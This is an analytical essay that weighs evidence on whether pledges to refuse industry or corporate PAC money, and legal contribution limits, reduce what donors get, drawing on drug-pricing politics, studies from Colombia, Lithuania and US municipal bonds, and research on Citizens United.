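In 2016 the Medicare agency proposed a trial that would reduce doctors' incentive to give patients the most expensive drugs. House members who sided with the industry against it had received an average of $23,344 in drug industry money, 82 per cent more than the $12,789 average for those who did not, according to Public Citizen's *Pharmaceutical Industry Funding Influences Lawmakers in Contentious Medicare Part B Reform Battle* (2016).

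Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for lower drug prices, compared lawmakers who had signed two letters criticising the trial with those who had not. The signers were 240 Republicans and 70 Democrats, and the non-signers were 119 Democrats and five Republicans. The comparison is therefore largely between the parties, and the drug industry has usually given more to Republicans.

Party alone could produce most of the gap. If every Republican received $25,000 and every Democrat $12,500, whatever they thought of the trial, the signers would average about $22,200 and the others about $13,000, a difference of 71 per cent. A better test would compare the 70 Democrats who signed with the 119 who did not, using donations made before the agency proposed the trial. Public Citizen's research director accurately called the pattern a correlation, but the title of the release claims influence.

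### The fight since 2022

Since losing in 2022, the industry has tried to shrink the negotiation programme, with some success. The ORPHAN Cures Act exempts drugs that treat more than one rare disease, and delays negotiation for drugs first sold for a rare disease and later for common ones. Republicans passed it in July 2025 as part of a large budget law. According to Patients For Affordable Drugs Now, a patient group that opposes the act, the CBO now puts its cost at $8.8 billion, up from about $5 billion.

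Two other bills would lengthen the wait before the government can select a drug for price negotiation. The EPIC Act would raise it from seven years to eleven for small-molecule drugs, which are mostly ordinary pills, and the MINI Act would do the same for certain genetically targeted medicines. Negotiated prices take effect two years after selection, so patients would wait at least 13 years from approval for them, by which time many pills are about to face competition from cheap generics. If the EPIC Act's terms had applied from the start, Medicare could not have negotiated prices for five of its first ten drugs.

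The bills' main supporters are drug companies and their trade associations. In *Hundreds of Lobbyists Hired to Undermine Drug Price Negotiations*, a Public Citizen report, Whiteman (2025) counted 545 pairings of a lobbyist with a client that worked on any of the three bills in the first nine months of 2025. In 501 of them, the client supported the bills. Novartis had 68 lobbyists, and the trade association PhRMA had 61. Some patient groups also lobbied in favour, but Whiteman found that they had ties to the industry. President Trump backed the EPIC Act's central idea in an April 2025 order telling the health department to work with Congress on treating pills like biological drugs.

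Cortez Masto took the opposite side. She joined Senators Welch and Wyden in proposing to undo much of the ORPHAN Cures Act without having refused drug industry money, and four years earlier she had been among its top recipients.

As in other industries, contributions are a small part of the drug industry's political spending. Drug companies and their lobbying groups gave members of Congress about $1.6 million in the first half of 2021, while lobbying on pharmaceutical policy cost $353 million over the whole year, according to AIS Health.

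In September 2026, members of both parties, not only the companies' usual allies, objected to a Medicare proposal connected with the negotiation law, arguing that it could discourage the development of new cancer treatments (Fox News, *Trump CMS faces bipartisan pushback over Medicare proposal*, 2026). The Trump administration still wrote the negotiation framework into formal rules in November, despite repeated industry lawsuits (Kansteiner, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*, 2026). Later that month, Medicare announced 2028 prices for 13 more drugs (Gardner, *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*, 2026).

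A Democratic Congress created the programme, and a Republican Congress later narrowed it. Democrats take power again in January 2027 and may try to expand it, according to *5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress* (Bilodeau, 2026). They may also agree with Trump on tying some American drug prices to the lowest paid in other developed countries.

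## Do refusal pledges reduce industry money or reroute it?

Refusal pledges probably reduce the industry money behind a candidate, but by less than the amount refused, because some business money still arrives through executives' personal gifts, leadership PACs and party committees. Small donors seem to replace most of the lost money, at least for candidates who can attract them. The evidence comes mainly from the pledge to refuse corporate PAC money, which covers every industry and has attracted more research than the fossil fuel and drug company pledges.

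### How the pledge spread

Barack Obama refused corporate PAC money when he ran for president in 2008, but few candidates for Congress copied him. In 2016 only 6 per cent of the House Democrats' top recruits refused it. In 2018 the share was 72 per cent, according to Roll Call's *How the ‘No Corporate PAC’ Pledge Caught Fire*.

The main organiser was End Citizens United, a PAC that campaigns for tighter campaign finance rules. Its polling in early 2017 suggested that voters saw money in politics as a cause of their everyday problems. Two special elections then made the pledge look less risky. Rob Quist refused corporate PAC money in Montana, which Trump had won by 20 points, and lost by less than ten points. Conor Lamb advertised his pledge on television and won a Pennsylvania district that Trump had also won by 20. Joe Cunningham of South Carolina refused all PAC money, so he had to return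 cheques from End Citizens United.

At least 185 Democrats made the pledge in the 2018 elections, according to *Deconstructing the ‘No PAC Money’ Pledge* (2019) by the Public Affairs Council, a trade association that defends corporate PACs. In the Congress seated after those elections, 52 members had made it, 35 of them newcomers. End Citizens United's *No Corporate PAC Democrats*, a list that includes winners of the November 2026 elections, names 25 senators and 74 representatives. The group's president, Tiffany Muller, said in an interview it published (End Citizens United, 2026) that fewer than ten members refused the money when the campaign began. More than 300 candidates signed the 2026 version, which also commits them to support banning stock trading by members of Congress and ending secret political donations.

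### Why challengers give up little

Challengers who pledge to refuse corporate PAC money are mostly giving up money they would not have been offered. Corporate PACs give nearly all their money to incumbents, who win about 90 per cent of the time, according to *Pledges Against Corporate PACs Do Little but Confuse and Harm* (Maxwell, 2020), written for the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most limits on political money. A Democratic campaign operative similarly told the news organisation NOTUS that few corporate PACs want to fund a Democrat who is challenging a Republican or running for an open seat, which makes refusing "an easy choice".

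Corporate PACs are also a narrow channel for industry money. They gave Democrats $149 million in 2017–18, while individuals in business gave $921 million, according to Fortune (2019). The individual total probably includes many people who weren't thinking of their employer when they gave, so it overstates industry's influence. But even a small part of it would rival the PAC total. Congress set the PAC cap of $5,000 per election in 1974 and has never raised it, while the cap for individuals has risen.

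Refusing corporate PAC money gets harder after a candidate wins. Emily Randall of Washington State refused it for six years as a state legislator and in her first race for Congress, then began accepting it immediately after she won in 2024. She said that she now held a safe seat and that her job was to raise money for colleagues who did not. House Democrats are expected to pay dues to the party's campaign arm, and one member told NOTUS that it is "really hard" to pay them in full without corporate money.

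Members who refuse corporate money often replace it by calling strangers for donations. In González and Goba's *The struggle of being a no-corporate-PAC-money Democrat*, several said they or their staff spend 10 to 20 hours a week on these calls. Pramila Jayapal, a well-known progressive, spends about two hours a month because most of her donations come from texts and emails. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts raised more than $1.1 million in the 2018 cycle, the last in which he took corporate PAC money, and about $750,000 between January 2025 and June 2026. He thinks going without that money is harder for a freshman without a national profile.

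Fundraising calls can weaken the case for the pledge, because a member who spends 15 hours a week asking individuals for large cheques is still giving access to donors, though to different ones.

### Who makes up the difference

Jenkins (2020) studied contributions to Democrats who made the pledge in the 2018 congressional elections. Pledging was associated with less money from business, labour and ideological PACs, and with more from "political PACs" and individuals. The extra money from individuals included small donations and donations from people affiliated with business or ideological interests. Candidates who pledged did no better in the elections.

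The increase in money from people in business is consistent with rerouting, but also with these candidates being unusually popular, since 2018 was a very good year for Democratic fundraising and many of the party's donors work for companies. The drop in union money is odd because the pledge doesn't exclude unions, though some candidates' refusal of all PAC money may explain it. Candidates who pledged may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their fundraising, so the study can't show how much of any change the pledge caused.

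Michelangelo Landgrave, a political scientist who worked with Jenkins on the experiment with city records requests, says in CU Boulder's *Voters' dislike of PAC donations cuts across political lines* that small donations often replace 70 to 80 per cent of the money candidates lose by refusing PAC donations. He attributes the finding to an earlier paper by one of his co-authors, probably the Jenkins study, so it should not count as separate evidence.

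Landgrave doubts that donations would keep replacing corporate money if every candidate refused it. Refusers now compete for a limited number of people who care enough about corporate money to reward them. If 400 candidates appealed to those people, each would presumably get less, unless many more people began to donate. The benefit of refusing may therefore shrink as the pledge spreads, while the cost to incumbents stays the same.

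### Executives who give instead

The best evidence on whether businesses themselves replace the money candidates refuse comes from an earlier wave of refusals. Richter and Werner (2013), in *Campaign Contributions from Corporate Executives in Lieu of Political Action Committees*, tracked donations by the chief executives of S&P 500 companies to congressional candidates from 1991 to 2008. Their sample included 51 candidates who refused corporate PAC money in at least one election. Most of these candidates accepted it in other elections, so the study could compare what the same company's chief executive gave the same candidate with and without the refusal.

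When a candidate started refusing corporate PAC money, chief executives whose company PACs had previously supported the candidate gave $64.86 more on average, while the PACs gave $547.80 less. The chief executives' extra giving therefore replaced about 12 per cent of the lost money. Chief executives of companies without a PAC did not measurably change their giving, which suggests that the increase was a substitute for PAC money.

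The average is small because most chief executives gave these candidates nothing. When chief executives in the sample did give to a candidate, they gave $1,364 on average, so an increase of $64.86 is equivalent to one extra $1,364 cheque for every 21 chief executives.

Twelve per cent probably understates how much of the PAC's money the company's executives replaced, because Richter and Werner counted only the chief executive's contributions. If seven or eight other executives at each company had responded as strongly, they would have replaced all of it. Nobody knows whether they did, but it is plausible. Government affairs officers, who manage companies' lobbying, told Richter and Werner that they draw up lists of candidates for executives to consider, and a useful lawmaker can stay on that list after refusing the PAC's cheque.

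*Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* also suggests that executives' gifts are partly strategic. It covers about 400,000 corporate leaders from 1999 to 2018 and finds that their donations to a member of Congress rise by 11 per cent when the member joins a committee relevant to their company. Without this motive, their total giving over the period would have been about $20 million lower. That isn't much for 20 years and nearly 15,000 companies, so most executives' donations probably have other motives.

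The candidates who refused PAC money before 2008 also differed from today's signers. A disproportionate number were Republicans, and many were incumbents whom companies already wanted to support. A Democrat who now campaigns against corporate influence may put executives off. Richter and Werner recognised this possibility, but their data end a decade before the pledge became common among Democrats.

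### Money that comes through the party

Leadership PACs offer a more visible way around the pledges. *How corporate PAC money gets to Democrats who swore it off* (Kalra, August 2026) reported that committees set up by the top three House Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, had given to candidates who refuse corporate PAC money. The same committees had taken donations from corporate interests, including Barclays, CVS and UnitedHealthcare.

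Cait Conley, a former Army officer who was challenging a Republican in New York, received $5,000 from Jeffries's committee and $5,000 from one linked to a group of moderate Democrats. Both committees had accepted money from the defence companies Honeywell and Lockheed Martin. Nearly half of the contributions Conley received from federal PACs came from committees that took corporate PAC money.

End Citizens United replied that taking money from leadership PACs does "not, in any way, equate to accepting corporate PAC money". Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, gave a better argument. He said a company giving to a leadership PAC gets none of the benefits of giving directly to the candidate who eventually receives the money.

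The sums involved also support the pledge's defenders. Conley raised $9.9 million, 95 per cent of it from individuals, according to End Citizens United's *The Midterms Proved Democrats Don’t Need Corporate Money to Win* (2026). Even if half of the remainder came from committees that accept corporate money, that would be about $250,000, and only part of it would be corporate money because those committees have other donors too.

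Beckel's argument is weaker when applied to the company's relationship with the party. Because of the pledge, Lockheed Martin may get nothing from Conley, but its donation can still earn goodwill from Jeffries, who leads the party in the House and whose help is worth more than a newcomer's. Jeffries in turn earns goodwill from Conley.

Democratic leadership PACs had given candidates $24 million by the end of June 2026, up from nearly $19 million at the same point in 2022. The pledge may have contributed to the increase. But Republican candidates received $34 million from leadership PACs, and hardly any Republicans refuse corporate PAC money, so politicians have other reasons to use these committees.

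Corporate PACs can also give to the party itself. According to The Daily Beast's *Lobbyists and Corporations Are Making It Rain for House Dems* (2019), the House Democrats' campaign arm raised $1.93 million from 143 corporate PACs in the first quarter of 2019, just after the pledge became popular, up from $1.32 million from 103 PACs two years earlier. Companies may have redirected money that individual members refused, but Democrats had also just won the House, and business donors usually give more to the majority party.

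### Lobbyists who lost their ticket

The pledge seems to have made access harder for some lobbyists. According to Campaign Legal Center, lobbyists employed by large corporations told Politico in 2019 that they found it harder to mingle with House Democrats, because corporate PAC cheques had been how they got into fundraisers. Lobbyists at outside firms were less affected. *Welcome to the swamp*, from the House Republicans' campaign arm (NRCC), reposts a passage of the same Politico report saying that the Democratic lobbyist Steve Elmendorf kept writing personal cheques to members who refused PAC money. Lobbyists were also passing around a list of 43 trade association PACs whose corporate ties might cause trouble for those members.

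Donors soon found ways to meet the newcomers. Members who accepted corporate PAC money held receptions where their donors could mingle with the incoming class, according to Roll Call's *These Democrats Swore Off PACs but Corporate Lobbyists Have a Plan* (2018). The next year, according to The Fulcrum, lobbyists for companies including Microsoft, Pfizer, AT&T and Boeing hosted fundraisers for House newcomers, some of whom had sworn off corporate PAC money.

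This evidence consists of what lobbyists told reporters. Nobody seems to have counted members' meetings with companies before and after a pledge, which would be the natural test. Pledges probably do modest harm to companies that rely on their own staff and help outside lobbyists who have money of their own.

### Whether voters reward refusal

*Do candidates benefit from rejecting PAC contributions?* describes an experiment in a large 2020 national survey, in which people said they were more willing to vote for, donate to and trust candidates who rejected PAC contributions. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Landgrave's research suggests that voters give a candidate's position on campaign money about as much weight as one on gun control.

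Refusing PAC money may not help every candidate. In *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, Dudley and Neff (2025) showed 1,666 people recruited online descriptions of primary candidates, varying the candidate's race, gender and funding. On average, people thought candidates who refused PAC money were more ethical, more likely to work for voters and more capable of winning. Dudley and Neff had expected the opposite on the last point, that PAC support would make a candidate look stronger. Most of the benefit went to the White candidates. Refusal made no significant difference to how people saw the Black woman, and for the Black man it changed only the impression that he worked for donors.

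These results are hard to reconcile with Jenkins's finding that pledging brought no electoral gain. One reason may be that researchers tell participants in an experiment about the candidate's funding, while many real voters never hear of it. Most voters in a general election also choose by party. And if nearly every Democrat in a competitive race has pledged, comparisons among Democrats can't provide much evidence of the pledge's electoral effect.

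End Citizens United argues that the 2026 elections settled the matter. It points to Senator Jon Ossoff, who raised $103.3 million in Georgia, and James Talarico, who raised $140.4 million in Texas, each with 99 per cent from individuals. These races show that some refusers can raise enormous sums and win. But the group chose them from among the winners in a year when Democrats took both chambers, and it did not report how often refusers lost. The individuals who gave may also include chief executives giving the legal maximum, not just small donors.

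Neither experiment tested whether voters would punish a member who pledged and later did an industry a favour. If voters would not, the pledge's popularity gives candidates a reason to sign but little reason to change their conduct in office.

### What small donors reward

Critics say small donors reward outrage. In *The rise of small donors is mostly making politics worse* (Grossmann, 2026), the political scientists Ray La Raja and Zach Albert discuss their book on small donors. They find that people who give less than $200 hold almost the same political views as larger donors, and that both groups are more partisan and ideological than people who don't give. Small donors also respond to provocation. Joe Wilson raised a great deal of money after shouting at President Obama during a speech to Congress, and so did Marjorie Taylor Greene after shouting at President Biden.

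Small donations are also concentrated. Since 2016 the ten most successful House candidates, out of a field of a thousand or more, have received 30 to 40 per cent of all small donations to House races. This supports Landgrave's doubt that small donors could replace corporate money for everybody, since a quiet member who works on technical legislation is unlikely to be among the ten.

Lochner, Seljan and colleagues (2026), in *Lilliputians at the Gate*, studied 572 state legislators in California, Oregon and Washington. Those who relied more on individual donors had more partisan records, and in most cases the link was stronger for small donors than for large ones. Lochner and colleagues make no causal claim, since extreme politicians may be better at raising small sums. In an experiment in *Giving to the Extreme*, donors penalised candidates more moderate than themselves five times as heavily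 as candidates more extreme than themselves. Corporate PACs, by contrast, usually want access and tend to support moderates. The PACs' trade association makes the same argument, though it has an obvious interest in doing so.

Small donors are still not a source of policy capture. Albert points out that someone who gives $25 can't expect a meeting or a favour, and gives mainly to support a side. Replacing a company's $5,000 with 200 such gifts removes a donor who wants something specific from the lawmaker. But if the critics are right, it also leads to a Congress with more performers and fewer people willing to negotiate, which may make it harder to pass any regulation, including rules that the industry opposes.

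### The People's Pledge

Signers still have to prepare for outside spending. Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois told González and Goba that she has to keep money in the bank in case AI, cryptocurrency or pro-Israel groups fund an opponent against her. The best-known attempt to limit outside spending by agreement was the "People's Pledge" between Republican Senator Scott Brown and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, in the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race.

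Under the agreement, if an outside group bought broadcast, cable or online ads that praised one candidate or attacked the other, the campaign that benefited had to pay half the cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. Brown paid when two groups ran ads on his behalf, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*.

The table compares the race with three other competitive Senate races that year. The figures come from a report by Common Cause, which supported the pledge, as cited in the Valley Advocate, a Massachusetts newspaper.

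| Senate race, 2012 | Outside groups' share of total spending | Money from undisclosed donors |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (with the pledge) | 9% | $3.3 million |
| Ohio | 47% | $14.1 million |
| Virginia | 62% | $19.8 million |
| Wisconsin | 64% | $13.6 million |

Massachusetts also had a smaller share of negative television advertising, about 36 per cent compared with an average of 84 per cent in the other three states, according to Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge*.

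Three states chosen by a supporter of the pledge are a weak comparison group, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. Brown and Warren still spent $82 million between them, in what was then the most expensive Senate race in history. Both could raise huge sums themselves, which made it easier to do without outside help. Their campaign money was at least subject to contribution limits, and they had to answer for their own ads.

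The agreement worked because the penalty fell on the candidate the group wanted to help. A super PAC cannot ignore this as easily as a candidate's request to stay away. But both candidates have to sign, and a candidate who expects more outside help than the opponent has good reason not to. *Outside money ban in Massachusetts Senate race is working* (Hartman and Moody, 2012) reports that Brown had pushed for the agreement after outside groups attacked him, and that by July political consultants were asking whether it would drive away voters in the November election, which Brown lost.

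Democrats Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch renewed the pledge for their 2013 special election primary and extended it to direct mail, but not to automated phone calls, according to Common Cause's *Citizens United Snubbed by Renewed Peoples Pledge*. Markey won and offered the same terms to his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, who refused, and outside groups paid for many negative ads. Many more candidates proposed such pledges in 2014, according to Common Dreams' *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014*, but a pledge takes effect only if the opponent accepts. Brown ran for the Senate again that year, in New Hampshire, and this time declined to take the pledge, which Public Citizen criticized in *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest*.

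## Do legal limits on contributions reduce what donors get?

Legal limits probably do reduce what donors get when the reward is a government contract. In Colombia and Lithuania, donors won fewer contracts, or won them less often, under stricter rules. Research on American bond underwriters suggests the same, but the evidence is weaker. The effect on legislation is much less certain. After the US Supreme Court struck down state bans on corporate election spending, corporate tax rates in the affected states may have fallen by about 5 per cent, but researchers disagree about whether the ruling caused the drop.

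Limits are easier to test than pledges because a limit applies to everyone in a place from a known date, not only to the candidates who choose it. But governments choose their limits, and a state with strict rules probably differs from a lax one in other ways. Some governments also reverse their decisions. California imposed limits, removed them and imposed them again, according to the economist Jeffrey Milyo, quoted by LSE (2014). The most convincing studies therefore look at limits that changed for reasons unrelated to the places being compared, such as a formula or a court ruling.

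### Colombian mayors and their donors

Colombia caps the money a mayoral campaign may raise according to the number of registered voters in the municipality. At 25,000 voters the cap jumps from 58 million pesos to 110 million (from about $17,000 to $32,000), and no donor may give more than a tenth of the cap. Towns just below and just above 25,000 voters should be much alike in everything except the cap, so a sudden difference between them is probably an effect of the cap. *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2022) applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to the mayoral elections of 2011. No other policy changes at 25,000 voters, and the paper found no sign that anyone had inflated the voter rolls to cross that line.

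Colombia also makes it unusually easy to see what donors receive, because a person and the company they own share one identity number. The researchers matched the identity numbers of reported donors to those of public contractors. They first tested whether mayors favoured donors at all by comparing donors to the winners of close races with donors to the runners-up. The winners' donors each got about three more contracts on average. One donor to the mayor of Amalfi gave $3,000, 22 per cent of the campaign's money, and later signed 86 contracts worth more than half a million dollars, only five of which went through competitive tender.

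Donors gained more under a looser cap. In a 2020 draft of the study, Gulzar and colleagues estimated that the mayor's donors each received 3.4 more contracts in towns just above the line, where the cap was looser, than in towns just below it. The two biggest donors to each winning campaign more than doubled their average gift under the looser cap, while the other donors gave about the same. Gulzar and colleagues conclude that a mayor who got much of the campaign's money from one or two people feels more pressure to return the favor. The public also got worse value, since donors' contracts were 7.4 percentage points more likely to run over budget in the towns with the looser cap.

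The mayors' records and margins of victory were similar on both sides of the line, which suggests that the looser cap didn't work by attracting more corrupt candidates or making elections less competitive. A bigger worry is that campaigns under the tighter cap hid some of their donors, whose contracts would then be missing from the count. But the number of reported donors was about the same on both sides. The share of contracts that were small purchases of office supplies, which donors often sell to the town, was also 7.3 percentage points higher under the looser cap, and that figure doesn't depend on honest reporting of donations.

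The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The main estimate for contracts uses data on 457 donors, and the estimates for cost overruns use about 200 contracts. The draft reported a 92 per cent increase in the value of overruns, while Gulzar and colleagues give 214 per cent in their summary of the published version. The estimated increase of 3.4 contracts is very large compared with the sample average of 0.28 per donor. A few people with dozens of contracts, like the donor in Amalfi, probably account for much of that increase.

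The study compares a tight cap with a looser one in small towns, at the first local elections held under mandatory electronic reporting. Colombia fined campaigns that broke the reporting rules that year and later dropped the fines. Gulzar and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as donors learn to get around the limits.

### Lithuania bans company donations

In December 2011 Lithuania's parliament banned companies from giving money to parties and campaigns, starting on 1 January 2012. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite 2020) examines whether companies that had donated became less successful at winning public contracts after the ban. The data cover 250,000 contracts from 2008 to 2013 and about 600,000 bids from more than 8,000 firms.

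Before the ban, donors were about nine percentage points more likely to win a tender than other bidders, or 6.5 points after adjusting for a firm's size, age and industry. After the ban, their chance of winning fell by 4.8 points relative to other firms. This estimate compares each firm with itself over time, and the success rates of donors and other firms had moved in parallel for years before the ban.

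Most Lithuanian contracts go to the lowest sealed bid, which leaves officials little room to favour anyone openly. Baltrunaite thinks officials leaked information about rival bids, which would let a donor bid just below the next-lowest offer. Before the ban, donors more often won by a narrow margin, and they lost their advantage mainly in tenders with several bidders. After the ban, they also cut their prices by an estimated 24 per cent. Public purchasing is about 14 per cent of Lithuania's economy, and former donors won 29 per cent of contracts, so she puts the extra cost of the old system at nearly 1 per cent of GDP (0.14 × 0.29 × 0.24). That is probably too high, because it applies the full price cut to everything the donors sold and assumes the ban was the only cause of the cut.

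The law that banned company donations also halved the maximum gift from an individual and began paying parties from the state budget, which supplied 66 per cent of the main parties' income in 2012. Individuals' donations did not rise to make up for the companies' money, but state funding gave parties less need to replace it. A country that banned company donations without funding its parties might see more of the money return by other routes.

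Lithuania also held a parliamentary election in October 2012, and a change of government could have ended donors' connections. But Baltrunaite found a drop of 2.8 points before the election and 5.9 points after it, and donors to both the opposition and the governing parties did worse. The election therefore can't explain the whole drop, though it may have contributed to the later part. She also considered whether companies had switched to bribes, and cited a survey in which the share of people who reported paying one fell from 34 per cent in 2010 to 26 per cent in 2012. This is weak evidence against a switch, because a survey of the public tells us little about what companies pay for contracts.

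Companies evidently valued the right to donate. Of the 162 donations parties received in December 2011, 158 arrived after parliament passed the ban. Firms that gave for the first time that month seem to have gained nothing.

### Bond underwriters in the United States

American states and cities borrow by issuing municipal bonds, and they pay banks, called underwriters, to sell the bonds to investors. The bank with the best bid gets the job in a competitive sale, while officials choose the bank in a negotiated sale. Officials long expected contributions from banks that hoped to be chosen, a practice that became known as "pay to play", according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board Gallery on Municipal Securities Regulation*.

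Rule G-37, written by the industry's own rule-making board, took effect on 25 April 1994, according to FINRA's *SEC Approves MSRB Rule G-37*. It bars a bank from negotiated business with a government for two years if the bank, its PAC, its executives or its municipal bond staff contribute to an official of that government who can influence the choice of underwriter. Staff may still give up to $250 per election to a candidate they can vote for, and gifts to political parties don't count. *Pay Now, Play Later* (Liu and Wang, 2021) describes these two exemptions as possible loopholes.

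Unlike an ordinary cap, this rule lets a bank give as much as other laws allow, but the bank then loses the business that the gift was meant to win. In December 1993 more than 40 firms endorsed a voluntary ban on contributions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Municipal Bond Underwriters Back Political Contribution Ban*, although they may have been hoping to avoid a stricter rule. In a 2014 interview in the SEC Historical Society's gallery, Martha Mahan Haines said the rule gave bankers an excuse to turn down a politician's request for money. If some banks had been paying because officials demanded it, a limit would protect those donors as well as the public. But an Alabama investment bank sued to stop the restrictions and lost, according to Rice Business' *When Politicians Steal, Taxpayers Pay the Bill*.

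Taxpayers seem to have benefited. *Corruption, Political Connections, and Municipal Finance* (Butler, Fauver and Mortal, 2009) found that underwriting fees were significantly higher in the pay-to-play era. Liu and Wang give the difference as 11.8 to 13.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $118,000 to $138,000 on a $100 million bond issue. The premium existed only in negotiated sales, where officials could do favours. This suggests that it didn't disappear merely because banking fees fell generally, which should have reduced the cost of competitive sales too. But the rule arrived along with the voluntary ban and a lot of bad publicity, and comparing the two periods can't separate their effects.

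The rule did not end pay to play. Liu and Wang studied the 94 largest underwriters of state bonds, using contributions from 1997 to 2013, and compared banks that gave in a state with similar banks that did not. They found two patterns that suggest banks were working around the rule:

- **Many small gifts.** Several employees of a bank each gave the same candidate $250 or less. The bank's share of the state's negotiated business then rose by about 2.3 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in such giving, from an average of 2.6 per cent.
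- **Large gifts and a wait.** Some banks gave more than $250 and accepted the two-year exclusion. Their market share did not rise in the first two years, but in the third and fourth years it rose by about 1.1 points per standard deviation, from an average of 1.15 per cent.

Banks gained only when the candidate they supported won, and they gained nothing in competitive sales. Both results are hard to explain if the donors were simply better banks, but the sample includes only 43 cases of the first pattern and 68 of the second. Gifts to parties were the largest on average but had no detectable effect on a bank's business, which suggests that money pushed from candidates to parties may buy less.

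Other research finds that contributing banks did better, although it does less to establish cause. Brown (2009) found that states sold their bonds for over 2 per cent too little when a politician chose an underwriter that had contributed, but not when the underwriter was chosen by auction. According to *Political Connections in the Municipal Bond Market*, a dissertation covering 1994 to 2013, contributing banks got 19.6 per cent more business than others and charged 4 per cent higher fees. It also associates a $1,000 contribution with $1,270 in extra pay for the bank. That return is much lower than in Colombia, where the average donor's contracts were worth 45 times the donation, although the American figure covers fees and the Colombian one covers the full value of the contracts.

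### After Citizens United

The evidence on legislation comes mostly from the removal of limits. In *Citizens United*, decided in January 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that governments may not ban companies and unions from spending independently on elections. The ruling ended such bans in 23 states but left their limits on direct contributions in place. These states had not chosen to change their laws, so researchers can compare them with states that never had a ban.

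Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, report that outside spending rose by 127 per cent in the states that lost their bans and by 48 per cent in the others. They then looked at five policies. Companies in general want lower corporate taxes and tort laws that make it harder to win large damages from them. Companies are divided about eminent domain, the government's power to take private land, and most have no stake in abortion or gun laws. If outside spending by companies changed policy, the first two policies should have changed and the other three should not have, which is roughly what happened.

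*Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson, 2022) used the same ruling and reported no significant effect on any tax outcome.

| | Gilens and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Compared each affected state with a weighted mix of unaffected states whose earlier policies had followed the same path | Compared 21 affected states with 27 unaffected ones, before and after the ruling |
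| Years | 2000–2016 | 2000–2020 |
| Top corporate tax rate | Down about 4%, statistically significant | Down about 5%, not statistically significant |
| Other results | Tort law moved towards business; no significant change on eminent domain, abortion or guns | No significant change in personal or sales taxes, tax breaks for single companies, or tax revenue |

The two studies' findings on the size of the effect hardly conflict. A 4 per cent cut takes a 7 per cent tax rate to about 6.7 per cent. Slattery and colleagues can rule out cuts larger than 10 to 20 per cent, which shows that the ruling did not cause a collapse in state taxes, but their study could easily have missed a cut this small. The 2023 published version of *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* is clearer about this than the draft, allowing for "a moderate economic effect" on corporate tax rates and revenues.

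The dispute is mainly about method. Slattery and colleagues think that building a comparison group out of weighted states leaves too much to the researcher's judgement. Their own approach is simpler, but its estimates have wider margins of error. Time may also matter. In their summary for the Cato Institute, corporate tax rates in the affected states were 2 per cent lower from 2010 to 2015 and 9 per cent lower from 2015 to 2020. The gap could have grown because companies needed several elections to change a legislature, or because the states drifted apart over ten years for unrelated reasons.

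Two other results from Gilens and colleagues suggest that the effect is real. Corporate tax fell by about 8 per cent in the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not by unions, where the ruling helped business most. They also found no similar shift in abortion and gun laws, which a general swing to the right after 2010 should have moved too. Several studies find that the ruling helped Republicans win state legislative seats. Gilens and colleagues adjusted for which party controlled each state, which would hide some of the effect if companies got lower taxes partly by electing Republicans. The finding on tort law is not contradicted by Slattery and colleagues, who did not study it.

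The bans may never have restrained companies much, because a firm that could not buy advertisements could still hire lobbyists, and its executives could still make political donations. If so, removing the bans would change little even if money has a large influence on policy.

It's also unclear whether the shift amounts to capture. According to *The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital*, a working paper on the same ruling, the incomes of both workers and businesses rose in the affected states, and regulation became lighter. The rise in workers' incomes counts against the idea that policy moved away from the public interest, but income figures leave out any harm that the discarded regulations had prevented.

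### Side effects

Limits also change who gets elected. Michael Barber found that American state legislatures were more polarised where individuals could give more, and less polarised where PACs could give more. This fits with access-seeking PACs tending to support moderates. A cap on PACs that leaves individuals free to give could therefore weaken an industry's influence but also make compromise harder. The frozen federal cap on PAC gifts has moved American law in that direction.

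Limits also affect the parties differently. Andrew Hall, cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that state bans on corporate contributions increased Democrats' share of campaign money and of state senate seats. La Raja and Schaffner found that bans on corporate spending had little effect on the balance between parties or the success of incumbents. The results may differ because Hall studied gifts to candidates, while La Raja and Schaffner studied independent spending. Balles (2024) found that after the spending bans ended, Republicans' share of television advertising in races for governor rose by 11 percentage points and the share of attack ads rose by 5.5 points. A party that expects to lose money from a limit has a reason to oppose it, whatever it thinks about corruption.

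In theory, a cap can even increase the total that donors spend. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in 1998 that when a rich donor and a poorer one compete for the same favour, the poorer one may give little because the rich one can always outbid him. A cap brings him back into the contest, and the two together may then pay more than before. Laboratory experiments by Aniol Llorente-Saguer, Roman Sheremeta and Nora Szech give this some support. People competed for prizes by making payments that they lost whether or not they won, and capping the payments encouraged weaker players and could raise the total. These experiments involved no politicians or voters, and the results in Colombia were different. Smaller donors there gave about the same under both caps, so the tighter cap mostly reduced what the biggest donors gave.

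### From contracts to laws

Contracts are the kind of favour contributions are most likely to buy. They easily meet McKay's three requirements, because a mayor can often award one almost alone, it benefits a single firm, and few voters notice. A major law needs hundreds of votes, benefits companies that never donated, and usually divides lawmakers by party. So we should expect limits to affect legislation less than contracts, and the small tax effect after *Citizens United* is consistent with that.

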